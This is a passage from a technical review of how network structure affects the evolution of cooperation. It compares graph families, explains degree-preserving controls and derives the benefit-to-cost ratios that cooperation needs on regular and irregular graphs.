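Rewiring also makes the degrees unequal. Each vertex keeps the k/2 edges whose fixed ends are attached to it, but it may lose some of its other k/2 edges and gain edges rewired from elsewhere. For large N, the variance of the degrees is (k/2)β(2 − β). With k = 6, the standard deviation rises from 0 at β = 0 to 0.75 at β = 0.1 and 1.7 at β = 1.

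Rewiring with β = 1 therefore does not produce an Erdős–Rényi graph, although descriptions of the model often call that end "random". Barrat and Weigt point out that every vertex still has at least k/2 neighbours. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 50 vertices and mean degree 6, two or three vertices typically have fewer than three neighbours, and the standard deviation of the degree is 2.3, compared with 1.7 in the rewired ring. The rewired ring also always has exactly 150 edges, while the number in an Erdős–Rényi graph varies from sample to sample.

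The effect of rewiring also depends on the software. A user of igraph, another network library, noticed that its small-world graphs contained vertices with too few neighbours. According to a reply in the forum thread *Minimum degree in a sample_smallworld() graph*, igraph rewires both ends of each edge. At β = 1 this does produce a uniformly random graph with a fixed number of edges, which can include isolated vertices. Two studies could therefore report the same k and β but use different families of graph.

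### Matching on mean degree

A vertex with more neighbours plays more games and faces more competitors. If one family has mean degree 5 and another has mean degree 25, any difference in cooperation may be due entirely to mean degree rather than to hubs, clustering or shortcuts. To compare the families, researchers have to give them the same mean degree.

Sweeping each family's own parameter does not keep mean degree equal across the families. In the ranges that Erovenko and Broom used, the fifth of ten settings is m = 5 for Barabási–Albert (mean degree 9), p = 0.5 for Erdős–Rényi (24.5), k = 7 for random regular (7) and k = 12 for Watts–Strogatz (12). Such sweeps show how each family responds to its own parameter, but comparing the families at "low", "middle" and "high" settings means comparing sparse graphs with dense ones. Plotting the results against measured mean degree helps if the families'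 ranges overlap. The Erdős–Rényi sweep has only two settings with a mean degree below 10, because p moves in steps of 0.1 and each step adds 4.9 neighbours. A sweep of β differs from these because it changes the network's structure without changing its mean degree.

Matching the families at an even degree k means using k directly for random regular and Watts–Strogatz graphs. Erdős–Rényi graphs need either an edge probability of p = k/(N − 1) or a fixed total of Nk/2 edges. For N = 50 and k = 6, that means p = 0.122 or 150 edges.

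The mean degree of a Barabási–Albert graph is hard to match to that of the other graphs because m must be a whole number. With 50 vertices, the default construction gives a mean degree of 5.64 for m = 3 and 7.36 for m = 4. One solution is to accept 5.64, which means 141 edges instead of 150, and lower the Erdős–Rényi p to 0.115 to match, though the random regular graph must still have degree 5 or 6. For an exact match, it is better to change the starting graph, which NetworkX's *barabasi_albert_graph* allows. Starting from a complete graph on 2m + 1 vertices gives exactly mN edges and a mean degree of exactly 2m, whatever N is. For m = 3, the starting graph has seven vertices and 21 edges, and the 43 newcomers add three edges each. The drawback is that the seven starting vertices, 14% of the graph, are all connected to each other and begin with twice as many neighbours as any newcomer.

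### Two controls that keep every degree

Graphs with the same mean degree can still differ in degree heterogeneity, clustering and path length at once. If cooperators do better on a Barabási–Albert graph than on a random regular one, hubs are the obvious explanation, but the way the hubs connect to one another could also be responsible. According to the review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), graphs grown by preferential attachment differ significantly from random graphs with a power-law degree distribution. Age is one likely source of the difference, since the oldest vertices have the highest degree and were the first able to connect.

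The configuration model isolates the effect of the degrees. It is a uniform distribution over all graphs in which each vertex has a given degree. One samples from it by giving each vertex as many stubs as its degree and pairing the stubs at random, as for a random regular graph. If the degrees come from a Barabási–Albert graph, the sampled graph has the same hubs, but their neighbours are random.

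Loops and double edges need more care here than with equal degrees. Fosdick and colleagues give the example of two vertices of degree 2 and two of degree 1. The only simple graphs with these degrees are paths through all four vertices. Of the 15 ways to pair the six stubs, eight give such a path and the other seven contain a loop or a double edge. The share of connected graphs is therefore 8 in 15 among all pairings and 100% once the flawed ones are discarded. Large hubs make flaws almost certain. With the degrees of a 50-vertex Barabási–Albert graph with m = 3, a raw pairing has well over a dozen loops and double edges on average, so redrawing until one has none is futile. Deleting the flawed edges would remove them mostly from the hubs and so change the degrees that the control should preserve.

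The stubs also explain why matched graphs differ in clustering. A neighbour reached along an edge has on average s = (mean squared degree − mean degree)/mean degree further stubs. Two neighbours of the same vertex are then joined with probability about s²/(N × mean degree). With N = 50, a graph in which every vertex has degree 6 has s = 5 and a clustering of 0.083, while the degrees of a Barabási–Albert graph with m = 3 give s of about 7.5 and a clustering of about 0.2. Hubs therefore create triangles by themselves in small graphs, and a configuration-model control keeps most of these triangles. The effect fades in larger populations because the probability is inversely proportional to N.

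The other control, degree-preserving edge swaps, starts from an existing graph and shuffles it.

1. Pick two edges at random, u–v and x–y.
2. Replace them with u–x and v–y, or with u–y and v–x, choosing between the two at random.
3. If the change would create a loop or a double edge, leave the graph as it is, but count the attempt.
4. Repeat for many times as many attempts as there are edges.

Each vertex in a swap loses one edge end and gains one, so its degree doesn't change. Fosdick and colleagues show that how illegal swaps are handled determines whether the process samples all graphs with the same degrees with equal probability, which is why step 3 counts the failures. After enough swaps, the procedure samples from the configuration model for simple graphs, without the impractically long wait for a random pairing that has no self-loops or repeated edges. If it is stopped early, it gives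 a graph partway between the original and the fully shuffled version.

Swaps are also useful on the Watts–Strogatz ring because they lower clustering and shorten paths while every vertex keeps exactly six neighbours. Ordinary rewiring also spreads the degrees, so a change in cooperation as β rises could come from clustering, path length or degree. With enough swaps, the ring becomes a random regular graph.

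Neither control guarantees a connected graph, so the check for disconnected samples applies here too. It matters most for trees. A Barabási–Albert graph with m = 1 has 49 edges, the minimum needed to connect 50 vertices, so a shuffled version that contains a cycle must be disconnected.

### The four families at mean degree near 6

The table uses N = 50, and its Barabási–Albert graphs grow from the default star. The clustering and path length values are approximate averages over many samples.

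| | Barabási–Albert | Erdős–Rényi | Random regular | Watts–Strogatz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | m = 3 | p = 0.122 | k = 6 | k = 6, β = 0.1 |
| Mean degree | 5.64 | 6 on average | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of degree | about 4 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Smallest degree | usually 3 | usually 1 or 2 | 6 | usually 4 or 5 |
| Clustering coefficient | about 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.09 | about 0.44 |
| Path length | 2–2.5 | 2–2.5 | 2–2.5 | about 3 |
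| Disconnected samples | none | about 8% | almost none | almost none |
| What the parameter changes | density and size of hubs | density, clustering and path length | density | β: clustering, path length and degree spread; k: density |

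## The benefit needed when everyone has the same number of neighbours

Random regular graphs are the easiest of the four families to analyse because every vertex has the same degree k, as in a Watts–Strogatz ring before rewiring. For such graphs, theory gives the critical ratio, the value of b/c above which weak selection favours a single cooperator. In a large population with death-birth updating, the critical ratio is k. Ohtsuki and colleagues found this rule with an approximation, and *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (Chen, 2013) proved it. In a population of 50, the critical ratio is higher than k, and if each vertex has enough neighbours, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour the cooperator.

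### One extra cooperator

Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours share a strategy and otherwise treats an individual's neighbours as independent of one another. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a random neighbour of a cooperator is also a cooperator, and q(C|D) the probability that a random neighbour of a defector is a cooperator.

Under weak selection, payoffs change the number of cooperators slowly, while the mix of neighbours around each type settles quickly. We can therefore find where the mix settles by ignoring payoffs and counting the edges that join two cooperators.

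1. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a dead defector, the newcomer has an edge to its parent. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours is a cooperator with probability q(C|D). The graph therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) of these edges on average.
2. When a defector's offspring replaces a dead cooperator, one neighbour is the defector parent. Each of the other k − 1 is a cooperator with probability q(C|C). The graph therefore loses (k − 1)q(C|C) of these edges on average.
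3. Without payoffs, both replacements are equally common, so gains and losses balance when (k − 1)q(C|C) = 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D).

A cooperator therefore has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector has. This difference arises because offspring live next to their parents.

When an individual dies, a cooperator and a defector next to it compete for the empty place. The dead individual gave both of them the same amount, so its contribution cancels out. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours and receives b from one more cooperator than the defector does. Its advantage is therefore b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

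For example, suppose k = 4 and half the population cooperates. Then q(C|C) is 2/3 and q(C|D) is 1/3, so, not counting the contested place, the cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and the defector has one. With c = 1 and b = 5, the cooperator earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the defector earns 5. With b = 3, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3.

The advantage b − ck does not depend on how many cooperators there are, so selection acts in the same direction from the first cooperator to the last. The fixation probability is therefore above 1/N when b − ck is positive and below 1/N when it is negative. In their supplement, Ohtsuki and colleagues treat the share of cooperators as a continuous quantity that drifts at random and is slightly biased by selection. For the donation game in a large population, their result simplifies to a fixation probability of about 1/N + (w/2)(b − ck).

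The approximation fails on a simple ring, where k = 2, but the critical ratio can be calculated exactly there because the descendants of one cooperator always form a single unbroken block. That calculation gives a ratio of 2, which agrees with the rule.

Ohtsuki and colleagues note that their rule resembles Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory, b/c > 1/r, where r is the relatedness between individuals. On a graph, 1/k corresponds to r. They also contrast their rule with an older condition from van Baalen and Rand, b/c > k²/(k − 1), for a model in which some vertices are empty. That condition concerns only whether rare cooperators begin to increase, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole process until the last defector is replaced.

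### Why the update rule matters so much

As on the row of five, competitors are two steps apart under death-birth updating but direct neighbours under birth-death. Under birth-death, the cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits, and the defector is ahead by ck, the cost of helping k neighbours, however large b is.

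Under imitation updating, the critical ratio is k + 2. The updating individual's own fitness counts alongside its neighbours', so both kinds of competition occur. Comparisons between two of its neighbours favour cooperators by b − ck, as under death-birth updating. Comparisons between the individual and a neighbour favour defectors by ck, as under birth-death updating. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of the first kind and k of the second. Direct neighbours differ in strategy (k − 1)/k times as often as two neighbours of the same individual do. The second kind of comparison therefore has 2/k times the weight of the first, and the cooperators' total advantage is b − ck − (2/k)ck, or b − c(k + 2).

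The birth-death result also holds without the approximation. In *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) prove that weak selection under birth-death lowers the cooperators' chance of fixation on every connected regular graph, from every starting arrangement. For a single cooperator, the reduction is proportional to c + b/(N − 1), which is the defectors' payoff advantage in a well-mixed population. The graph therefore gives cooperators no protection, and a larger benefit slightly lowers their chance of fixation.

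### The simulations of 2006

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on five types of graph:

- unrewired rings
- triangular, hexagonal and square lattices
- random regular graphs
- random graphs with a given mean degree
- scale-free graphs of the Barabási–Albert type

Mean degrees ran from 2 to 10, and populations had 100 or 500 members. Each run started with one randomly placed cooperator and ended when cooperators died out or took over. Selection intensity was w = 0.01. Each plotted point is the fraction of a million runs in which cooperators took over, and the program generated a new graph every thousand runs so that no single unusual graph could distort the result. With a fixation probability near 0.01, a million runs give a standard error of about 0.0001, which is small enough to show slight departures from 1/N. The team simulated death-birth updating at both population sizes and imitation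 at N = 100, but did not simulate birth-death updating. None of the five graph types was a partly rewired ring.

The fixation probability rose above 1/N close to b/c = k under death-birth updating and close to b/c = k + 2 under imitation updating. The actual thresholds tended to be somewhat above these values, but the difference was smaller at N = 500 than at N = 100. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore described b/c > k as necessary but not sufficient in a finite population.

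The departures were larger on the graphs with unequal degrees, especially at mean degree 10. Scale-free graphs fitted slightly less well than random graphs. The team presumed this was because their degrees vary more, but could not derive it, since their derivation covers only regular graphs with N much larger than k. These graphs are not regular, and with a mean degree of 10 in a population of 100, N is only ten times k.

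### The exact critical ratio in a finite population

Pair approximation is exact on an infinite tree, where paths never close into loops. A regular graph with 50 vertices has plenty of loops, so it isn't obvious that the rule should survive. Chen's theorem removes the doubt. On any connected k-regular graph with N vertices, death-birth updating under weak selection favours a randomly placed cooperator if

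b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2),

provided that k is less than N/2. Below this value, selection opposes cooperation. When k is N/2 or more, selection opposes it whatever the benefit. The same critical ratio applies to any number n of cooperators placed at random, with n/N as the neutral benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, Taylor, Day and Wild had already derived this formula for a more symmetrical class of graphs. Chen showed that the symmetry is unnecessary.

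The proof traces ancestry backwards. When payoffs have no effect, each individual inherited its strategy from a random neighbour, who inherited it from another random neighbour, and so on. An ancestral line is therefore a random walk on the graph. Two individuals whose lines have met must share a strategy, and the longer their lines take to meet, the more likely the two are to differ.

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the mean meeting times of individuals at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Meng and Masuda (2022), in *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, write the condition for cooperation as b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. Under death-birth updating, competitors are two steps apart, so the cost c is multiplied by t₂. An individual receives the benefit b from neighbours one step away, and its competitor receives it from individuals three steps away. The benefit therefore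 helps cooperators only to the extent that individuals three steps apart are less alike than direct neighbours.

All three times follow from the fact that a random walk on a regular graph visits every vertex equally often in the long run, and so takes N steps on average to return to where it started.

- After one step, the walk is at a neighbour and has N − 1 steps to go on average, so t₁ = N − 1.
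- After two steps, it has N − 2 to go, so t₂ = N − 2.
- A third step would leave N − 3, except that with probability 1/k the second step has already taken the walk home. In that case it has begun a new round trip of N steps. Hence t₃ = N − 3 + N/k.

(These are times for one walker to reach a fixed vertex. On a regular graph they are proportional to the times for two walkers to meet, so the comparison is unaffected.)

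Clustering does not affect the condition on a k-regular graph. The argument uses the chance that a random walk returns to its starting node in two steps, which is 1/k on every such graph. Triangles allow a return in three steps, but that would first affect the meeting time at four steps, which does not appear in the condition.

Substituting the three times gives (N/k − 2)b > (N − 2)c, which is Chen's result. The cut-off occurs where N/k − 2 is zero, when everyone is connected to half the population. Individuals three steps apart are then as alike as direct neighbours, so cooperators help their competitors as much as themselves.

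The table gives the critical ratios for N = 50. The imitation column uses the formula for imitation in Chen's paper, rearranged as ((k + 2)N − 2k − 2)/(N − 2k − 2).

| Degree k | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.27 | 5.76 |
| 6 | 7.58 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 22.2 | 28.1 |
| 23 | 276 | 601 |
| 24 | 576 | no b/c is enough |
| 25 or more | no b/c is enough | no b/c is enough |

At N = 50, the simple rule is fairly accurate for k = 3 but inaccurate for k = 12. Doubling the degree from 6 to 12 nearly triples the benefit needed. The rule quickly becomes more accurate as the population grows. With k = 6, the critical ratio falls from 7.58 at N = 50 to 6.68 at N = 100 and 6.06 at N = 1,000.

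The formula also explains much of what Ohtsuki and colleagues saw on graphs with unequal degrees. For a regular graph with k = 10, it gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 12.25 at N = 100 and 10.4 at N = 500. Even if every node in their graphs with mean degree 10 had had the same degree, cooperation would probably have needed a ratio above 10 for its fixation probability to exceed 1/N, so only the remaining difference can be due to hubs.

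The next table gives fixation probabilities for N = 50, k = 6, b = 10, c = 1 and w = 0.001, and includes only the part of the effect that is proportional to w. The neutral value is 0.0200.

| Update rule | Fixation probability of one cooperator |
|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.0209 |
| Imitation | 0.0198 |
| Birth-death | 0.0165 |

A benefit of ten times the cost is enough under death-birth and just short of enough under imitation.

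### Every sample graph has the same critical ratio

Chen's formula depends on the population size N and the degree k, but not on which vertices are joined. Every connected random regular graph with the same N and k therefore has the same critical ratio for a randomly placed cooperator. The fixation probabilities on these graphs can differ only in terms of order w² and higher.

The formula also applies to the unrewired ring lattice. With N = 50 and k = 6, the lattice has much higher clustering and longer paths than a random regular graph, but both have a critical ratio of 7.58. Degree-preserving edge swaps leave this ratio unchanged as long as the graph remains connected. Ordinary Watts–Strogatz rewiring makes the degrees unequal, so the formula no longer applies, although the random-walk method can be extended to such graphs.

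Under these conditions, sampling more random regular graphs with the same N and k adds no information about the critical ratio. If ten graphs with k = 6 seem to have ten different critical ratios, the likely causes are too few runs, selection that is too strong for the formula, or a mistake in the program. Random regular graphs are therefore useful for testing simulation code. With death-birth updating, N = 50 and k = 6, the fixation probability should cross 0.02 near b/c = 7.58. If code misses this value, its results for Barabási–Albert graphs are not reliable either.

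It also makes no difference whether individuals add up their payoffs or average them, because averaging divides everyone's total by the same k. Meng and Masuda average payoffs and get the same critical ratio. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extend the theory to graphs whose edges can have different weights, as long as the weights at each vertex add up to the same total. They summarise the graph's influence with an "effective degree".

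### Starting arrangements still matter

The critical ratio depends on the starting arrangement when there is more than one cooperator and they are not placed at random. Chen and colleagues give a formula for any arrangement on a regular graph under death-birth updating. It uses the proportion of cooperators, the number of edges between cooperators and defectors, and the number of two-step walks from a cooperator to a defector. The table shows the results for the ring with N = 50 and k = 6.

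| Starting arrangement | Neutral benchmark | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator anywhere | 0.02 | 7.58 |
| Two cooperators side by side | 0.04 | 7.32 |
| 25 cooperators placed at random | 0.5 | 7.58 |
| 25 cooperators alternating with defectors | 0.5 | 7.96 |
| 25 cooperators in one block | 0.5 | 6.25 |

Scattering cooperators at random over half the vertices, as many simulation studies do, gives the same critical ratio as starting with a single cooperator. This is an average over placements, and the ratio for a particular placement can be higher or lower. Putting the cooperators in a block lowers the ratio, because most of them then have only cooperators as neighbours.

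Clustering also begins to matter, because the critical ratio for two adjacent cooperators falls as they share more neighbours. On the ring, two cooperators side by side share four neighbours, and the critical ratio is 7.32. In a random regular graph of the same size and degree, the ratio is 7.45 if the two cooperators share no neighbours.

Richter (2018), in *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs*, analysed every starting arrangement of cooperators on six graphs with 12 vertices and k = 3. He reports a structure coefficient σ, which converts to a critical ratio of (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). For one cooperator, the ratio is 5 on all six graphs. For the best placement of two cooperators, it is 4.42 on the four graphs that contain triangles and 4.67 on the two that do not. The best arrangement of any number of cooperators lowers the ratio to 3.64 on one graph but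 only to 4.06 on another, and the worst raises it to 6 on five of the six. The ratio tends to be lowest when the cooperators are close together.

Starting with more cooperators can make it harder for selection to favour cooperation. Chen and colleagues show a graph with nine vertices and k = 4 on which a single cooperator has a critical ratio of 28, but no benefit is enough for one arrangement of several cooperators. They also show a graph on which selection can never favour a single cooperator but can favour a particular group when b/c exceeds 42. These are extreme cases, with k close to half the population. For fixed k, the critical ratios of all arrangements on all k-regular graphs approach k as N grows. Chen and colleagues' bound on the difference from k applies only when N exceeds 4k² + 1, which is 145 for k = 6, so it does not cover N = 50.

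### Stronger selection can separate the graphs again

The error in Chen's formula is at most a constant times w², and the constant depends on the graph. Once selection is strong enough for this error to matter, fixation probabilities can therefore differ between two graphs with the same N and k, or between two starting vertices on the same graph. Halving w and rerunning the simulation is a simple way to check whether selection is weak enough for the formula. If it is, the difference between the fixation probability and 1/N should roughly halve too.

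## The benefit needed when numbers of neighbours differ

On a regular graph, the critical ratio depends only on the population size and the degree. When degrees differ, it also depends on which vertices are connected. Two Barabási–Albert graphs with the same N and m therefore generally have different critical ratios, and so do two Erdős–Rényi graphs or two rewired Watts–Strogatz graphs.

We can still calculate the ratio for a given graph without simulating evolution. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that works for every connected graph under death-birth updating and weak selection. In the paper's main model, individuals average their payoffs over their neighbours instead of adding them up. The method extends the random-walk argument behind Chen's formula for regular graphs.

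### Tracing two lines of ancestors

As in the regular case, ancestral lines without selection are random walks. Start one line at vertex i and another at vertex j. At each step, pick one of the two at random and move it, and stop when they meet. The mean number of steps this takes is the coalescence time τ(i, j). It is 0 if i and j are the same vertex, and otherwise

τ(i, j) = 1 + ½ × (average of τ after line i moves) + ½ × (average of τ after line j moves).

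Each pair of vertices has one such equation, so a graph with 50 vertices has 1,225 of them. Allen and colleagues solved the equations for a graph with 1,000 vertices and mean degree 4 in 12 seconds on a 2011 laptop. An exact fixation probability for selection of any strength, however, generally requires an equation for almost every arrangement of cooperators and defectors, and 50 vertices have about 10¹⁵ arrangements.

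The times t₁, t₂ and t₃ from the regular case are averages of these coalescence times over short random walks. Each walk starts at a vertex chosen with probability proportional to its degree and takes n random steps, and tₙ is the average coalescence time between the walk's first and last vertices.

When one mutant starts on a random vertex and the process runs forwards without selection, the coalescence time τ(i, j) also measures how long vertices i and j differ. Allen and colleagues prove that it equals the expected number of time steps during which they hold different strategies before one strategy fixes. If the process lasts T time steps on average, individuals n steps apart therefore hold the same strategy for an average of T − tₙ time steps.

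We can now compare a cooperator's payoff with that of its rivals, which are two steps away under death-birth updating:

| | Cooperator | Rival two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Pays c | for all T steps | for T − t₂ steps, when it also cooperates |
| Receives b from a neighbour | for T − t₁ steps | for T − t₃ steps |

Selection favours cooperation if the left-hand column gives the higher payoff. T cancels, leaving the same condition as before, b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so the critical ratio is

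t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The fixation probability of one randomly placed cooperator is 1/N + (w/2N) × [b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂], plus terms of order w². The critical ratio is infinite if t₃ equals t₁ and negative if t₃ is smaller than t₁. In both cases, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. When the ratio is negative, selection can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm one's neighbours. On a triangle, for example, the ratio is −2, so selection favours a spiteful act if the harm is more than twice the cost.

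### A path of four vertices

The smallest graph on which selection can favour cooperation is a path of four vertices, 1–2–3–4. By symmetry, it has only four different coalescence times.

1. From 1 and 2, the line at 1 can only move to 2, where the lines meet. The line at 2 moves to 1, where they also meet, or to 3. Hence τ(1,2) = 1 + ¼τ(1,3).
2. From 2 and 3, either line moves onto the other half the time and away from it half the time. Hence τ(2,3) = 1 + ½τ(1,3).
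3. From 1 and 3, τ(1,3) = 1 + ½τ(2,3) + ¼τ(1,2) + ¼τ(1,4).
4. From 1 and 4, either move leaves the lines two apart, so τ(1,4) = 1 + τ(1,3).

Substituting the other three equations into the third gives τ(1,3) = 2 + (9/16)τ(1,3), so τ(1,3) = 32/7. The others follow.

| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 15/7 |
| 2 and 3 | 23/7 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 32/7 |
| 1 and 4 | 39/7 |

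A one-step walk is equally likely to cross each of the three edges, so t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 2/3 and otherwise ends two vertices away, so t₂ = (1/3)(32/7) = 32/21. A three-step walk starts and finishes at opposite ends of an outer edge with probability 1/2, of the middle edge with probability 5/12 and of the whole path with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21.

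The critical ratio is therefore (32/21)/(61/21 − 53/21) = 32/8 = 4. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is 1/4 + w/21. The path's mean degree is 1.5, so a rule based on mean degree would be badly wrong. Joining the two ends makes a ring in which everyone is connected to half the population, and no benefit is then large enough to favour cooperation.

### Why stars fail and pairs of stars succeed

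On a star, every step of a random walk goes from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub. Walks of one and three steps both have one end at the hub and the other at a leaf, so t₃ = t₁ and the critical ratio is infinite.

The same result can be shown directly. When a leaf dies, the hub always replaces it, because the hub is its only neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete for its place. The leaves all had the hub as their only neighbour, so either they all received b or none did. Cooperating leaves also paid c, so they always have lower payoffs than defecting leaves. This argument doesn't need weak selection, and it holds for both summed and averaged payoffs. Consistent with it, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009) found by calculation and simulation in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs* that a cooperator's fixation probability on a star is below the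 neutral value at every benefit-to-cost ratio and every strength of selection.

Joining the hubs of two large stars with one edge lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2. The edge makes cooperators compete with defectors who receive almost none of the benefit. Suppose one star is all cooperators and the other all defectors. When the defecting hub dies, its leaves have payoffs of 0, while the neighbouring cooperating hub averages nearly b − c from its own leaves. When the cooperating hub dies, its leaves each have b − c, while the defecting hub has almost nothing.

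For two stars with n leaves each, Allen and colleagues give the exact ratio as

(n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)].

With n = 1 this is the path of four vertices, and the formula gives 4 again. With n = 24 there are 50 vertices and the ratio is 2.57. The ratio depends slightly on where the extra edge is placed. For large stars, joining a leaf of one to the hub of the other gives 3, and joining two leaves gives 14/5. Joining the leaves of a single large star in pairs gives 8.

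Joining the hubs of more large stars to one another lowers the critical ratio further. For m stars it is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which approaches 3/2 as m grows. The mean degree of such a graph is close to 2, so the critical ratio is below the mean degree when there are four or more stars.

### When choices are returned

Allen and colleagues explain results like these with a quantity pᵢ, the probability that a random neighbour of vertex i picks i when it chooses one of its own neighbours at random. It equals the average of 1/degree over i's neighbours, so it is high when those neighbours have few other contacts.

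In large graphs where no vertex is too dominant, the critical ratio is 1/p̄, where p̄ is a weighted average of the pᵢ. The weight of a vertex is its degree times its remeeting time, the mean time two lines starting there take to meet again.

If all remeeting times were equal, the weights would be proportional to degree, p̄ would be exactly one over the mean degree, and the critical ratio would equal the mean degree, however unequal the degrees were. The ratio is higher than the mean degree if remeeting takes longer at vertices with low pᵢ. I expect this on most random graphs, because a line that steps to a well-connected neighbour is unlikely to come straight back. Clusters of stars have the opposite pattern, because their hubs have pᵢ close to 1 and, in a large cluster, the remeeting time is about twice as long for a hub as for a leaf.

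The formula also covers edges of different strengths. If each individual has one partner with whom it interacts far more than with anyone else, both pᵢ and the critical ratio approach 1. Selection then favours almost any cooperative act with b greater than c, even if everyone also has many weak ties.

### A survey of 1.3 million random graphs

Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million graphs from ten random models. Each graph began with 100 to 150 vertices. When a graph was disconnected, they kept only its largest component.

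| Model | Graphs | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 100,000 | varying p |
| Small world | 100,000 | ring with k from 2 to 10, plus random shortcuts |
| Barabási–Albert | 100,000 | m from 1 to 10 |
| Random recursive (growth without preference for hubs) | 100,000 | m from 2 to 8 |
| Holme–Kim (preferential attachment with extra triangles) | 200,000 | m from 2 to 4 |
| Klemm–Eguíluz (clustered, with hubs) | 200,000 | m from 3 to 5 |
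| Preferential attachment with a weaker pull towards hubs | 200,000 | m from 1 to 7 |
| Forest fire (newcomers copy links outwards from a contact) | 100,000 | both spreading probabilities below 0.15 |
| Two to five islands grown by preferential attachment | 100,000 | varying density between islands |
| Islands of Erdős–Rényi graphs | 100,000 | varying density within and between islands |

In 71% of the graphs the critical ratio was positive, so a large enough benefit could favour cooperation. Every positive ratio exceeded the graph's mean degree. As mean degree rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible, but the ratio varied widely among graphs with the same mean degree.

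The figure of 71% pools all ten models and depends on the chosen settings. Including more dense graphs would lower it, and including more sparse ones would raise it. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with N = 100 and p = 0.5, the degrees have a mean of 49.5 and a standard deviation of only 5, so the graph is nearly regular. Cooperation should therefore become impossible at close to the same point as on a regular graph, when the mean degree is about half the population. The Barabási–Albert graphs in the survey are much sparser, with mean degrees of at most about 19, but the formula for regular graphs is unreliable for them because they have hubs.

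The survey omits two of the four families in this comparison, random regular and Watts–Strogatz graphs. Chen's formula already gives the benefit needed on random regular graphs. The survey's small-world graphs came from the variant that adds shortcuts without removing edges, so higher density alone could explain any fall in cooperation as shortcuts are added.

The team also tested the formula by simulating evolution on a Barabási–Albert graph with N = 100 and m = 3, and on three graphs from other models. They ran half a million trials for each benefit, with c = 1 and w = 0.025. The fixation probability crossed 1/N at a benefit-to-cost ratio close to the calculated one, so the formula still works when cooperating reduces fitness by 2.5%.

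Real networks with the same mean degree can also have different critical ratios. The social network of the Framingham Heart Study, with 5,253 people and a mean degree of 6.5, has a critical ratio of 7.96. A co-authorship network of 4,159 physicists has the same mean degree but a critical ratio of 6.6.

### Every graph with up to seven vertices

A random survey could miss unusual graphs, so Allen and colleagues also worked through every connected graph with three to seven vertices.

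| Vertices | Connected graphs | Positive ratio | Infinite ratio | Negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

Here too, every positive ratio was above the mean degree. The clusters of stars are exceptions, but such exceptions require a special structure and more than seven vertices.

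The enumeration also shows that the list of degrees does not determine the critical ratio. In one example, the six vertices have degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which allow exactly two connected graphs. Each has a central vertex with three arms, whose lengths are 1, 2 and 2 in the first graph and 1, 1 and 3 in the second. Solving the coalescence equations gives a critical ratio of about 3.02 for the first and 3.11 for the second. The difference is small, but degree cannot be its cause. A configuration-model control therefore keeps the degrees fixed but not the critical ratio, except on regular graphs.

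### Testing the shortcuts

The simplest estimate of the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs is the network's mean degree. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested it as a rough guide for irregular graphs, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) later derived it by an approximation in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*. They tracked the share of edge ends that belong to cooperators, instead of the share of individuals who cooperate, so a hub counts in proportion to its degree. Their result holds for any distribution of degrees when a cooperator bears a cost c for each neighbour.

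Their simulations came closer to this threshold than those of Ohtsuki and colleagues, and they suggested that the earlier team had used too few runs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on a star, whose mean degree is just under 2, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation, however many runs are used.

In 2011, Konno proposed a different shortcut, which takes the critical ratio to be the expected degree of a randomly chosen neighbour of a randomly chosen vertex. Neighbours tend to have more contacts than randomly chosen vertices, because a vertex with many contacts is a neighbour of many others. Konno's value is therefore higher than the mean degree whenever degrees differ. Allen and colleagues found it reasonable for many of their 1.3 million graphs, but the exact ratio still varied considerably among graphs with the same Konno value.

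Both shortcuts are easy to check on graphs with a known answer:

| Graph | Mean degree | Konno's value | Exact critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of four vertices | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Six vertices, arms of 1, 2 and 2 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 3.02 |
| Six vertices, arms of 1, 1 and 3 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Random regular, N = 50, k = 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.58 |
| Two stars joined at the hubs, N = 50 | 1.96 | 24.1 | 2.57 |
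| Star, N = 50 | 1.96 | 48.0 | no b/c is enough |
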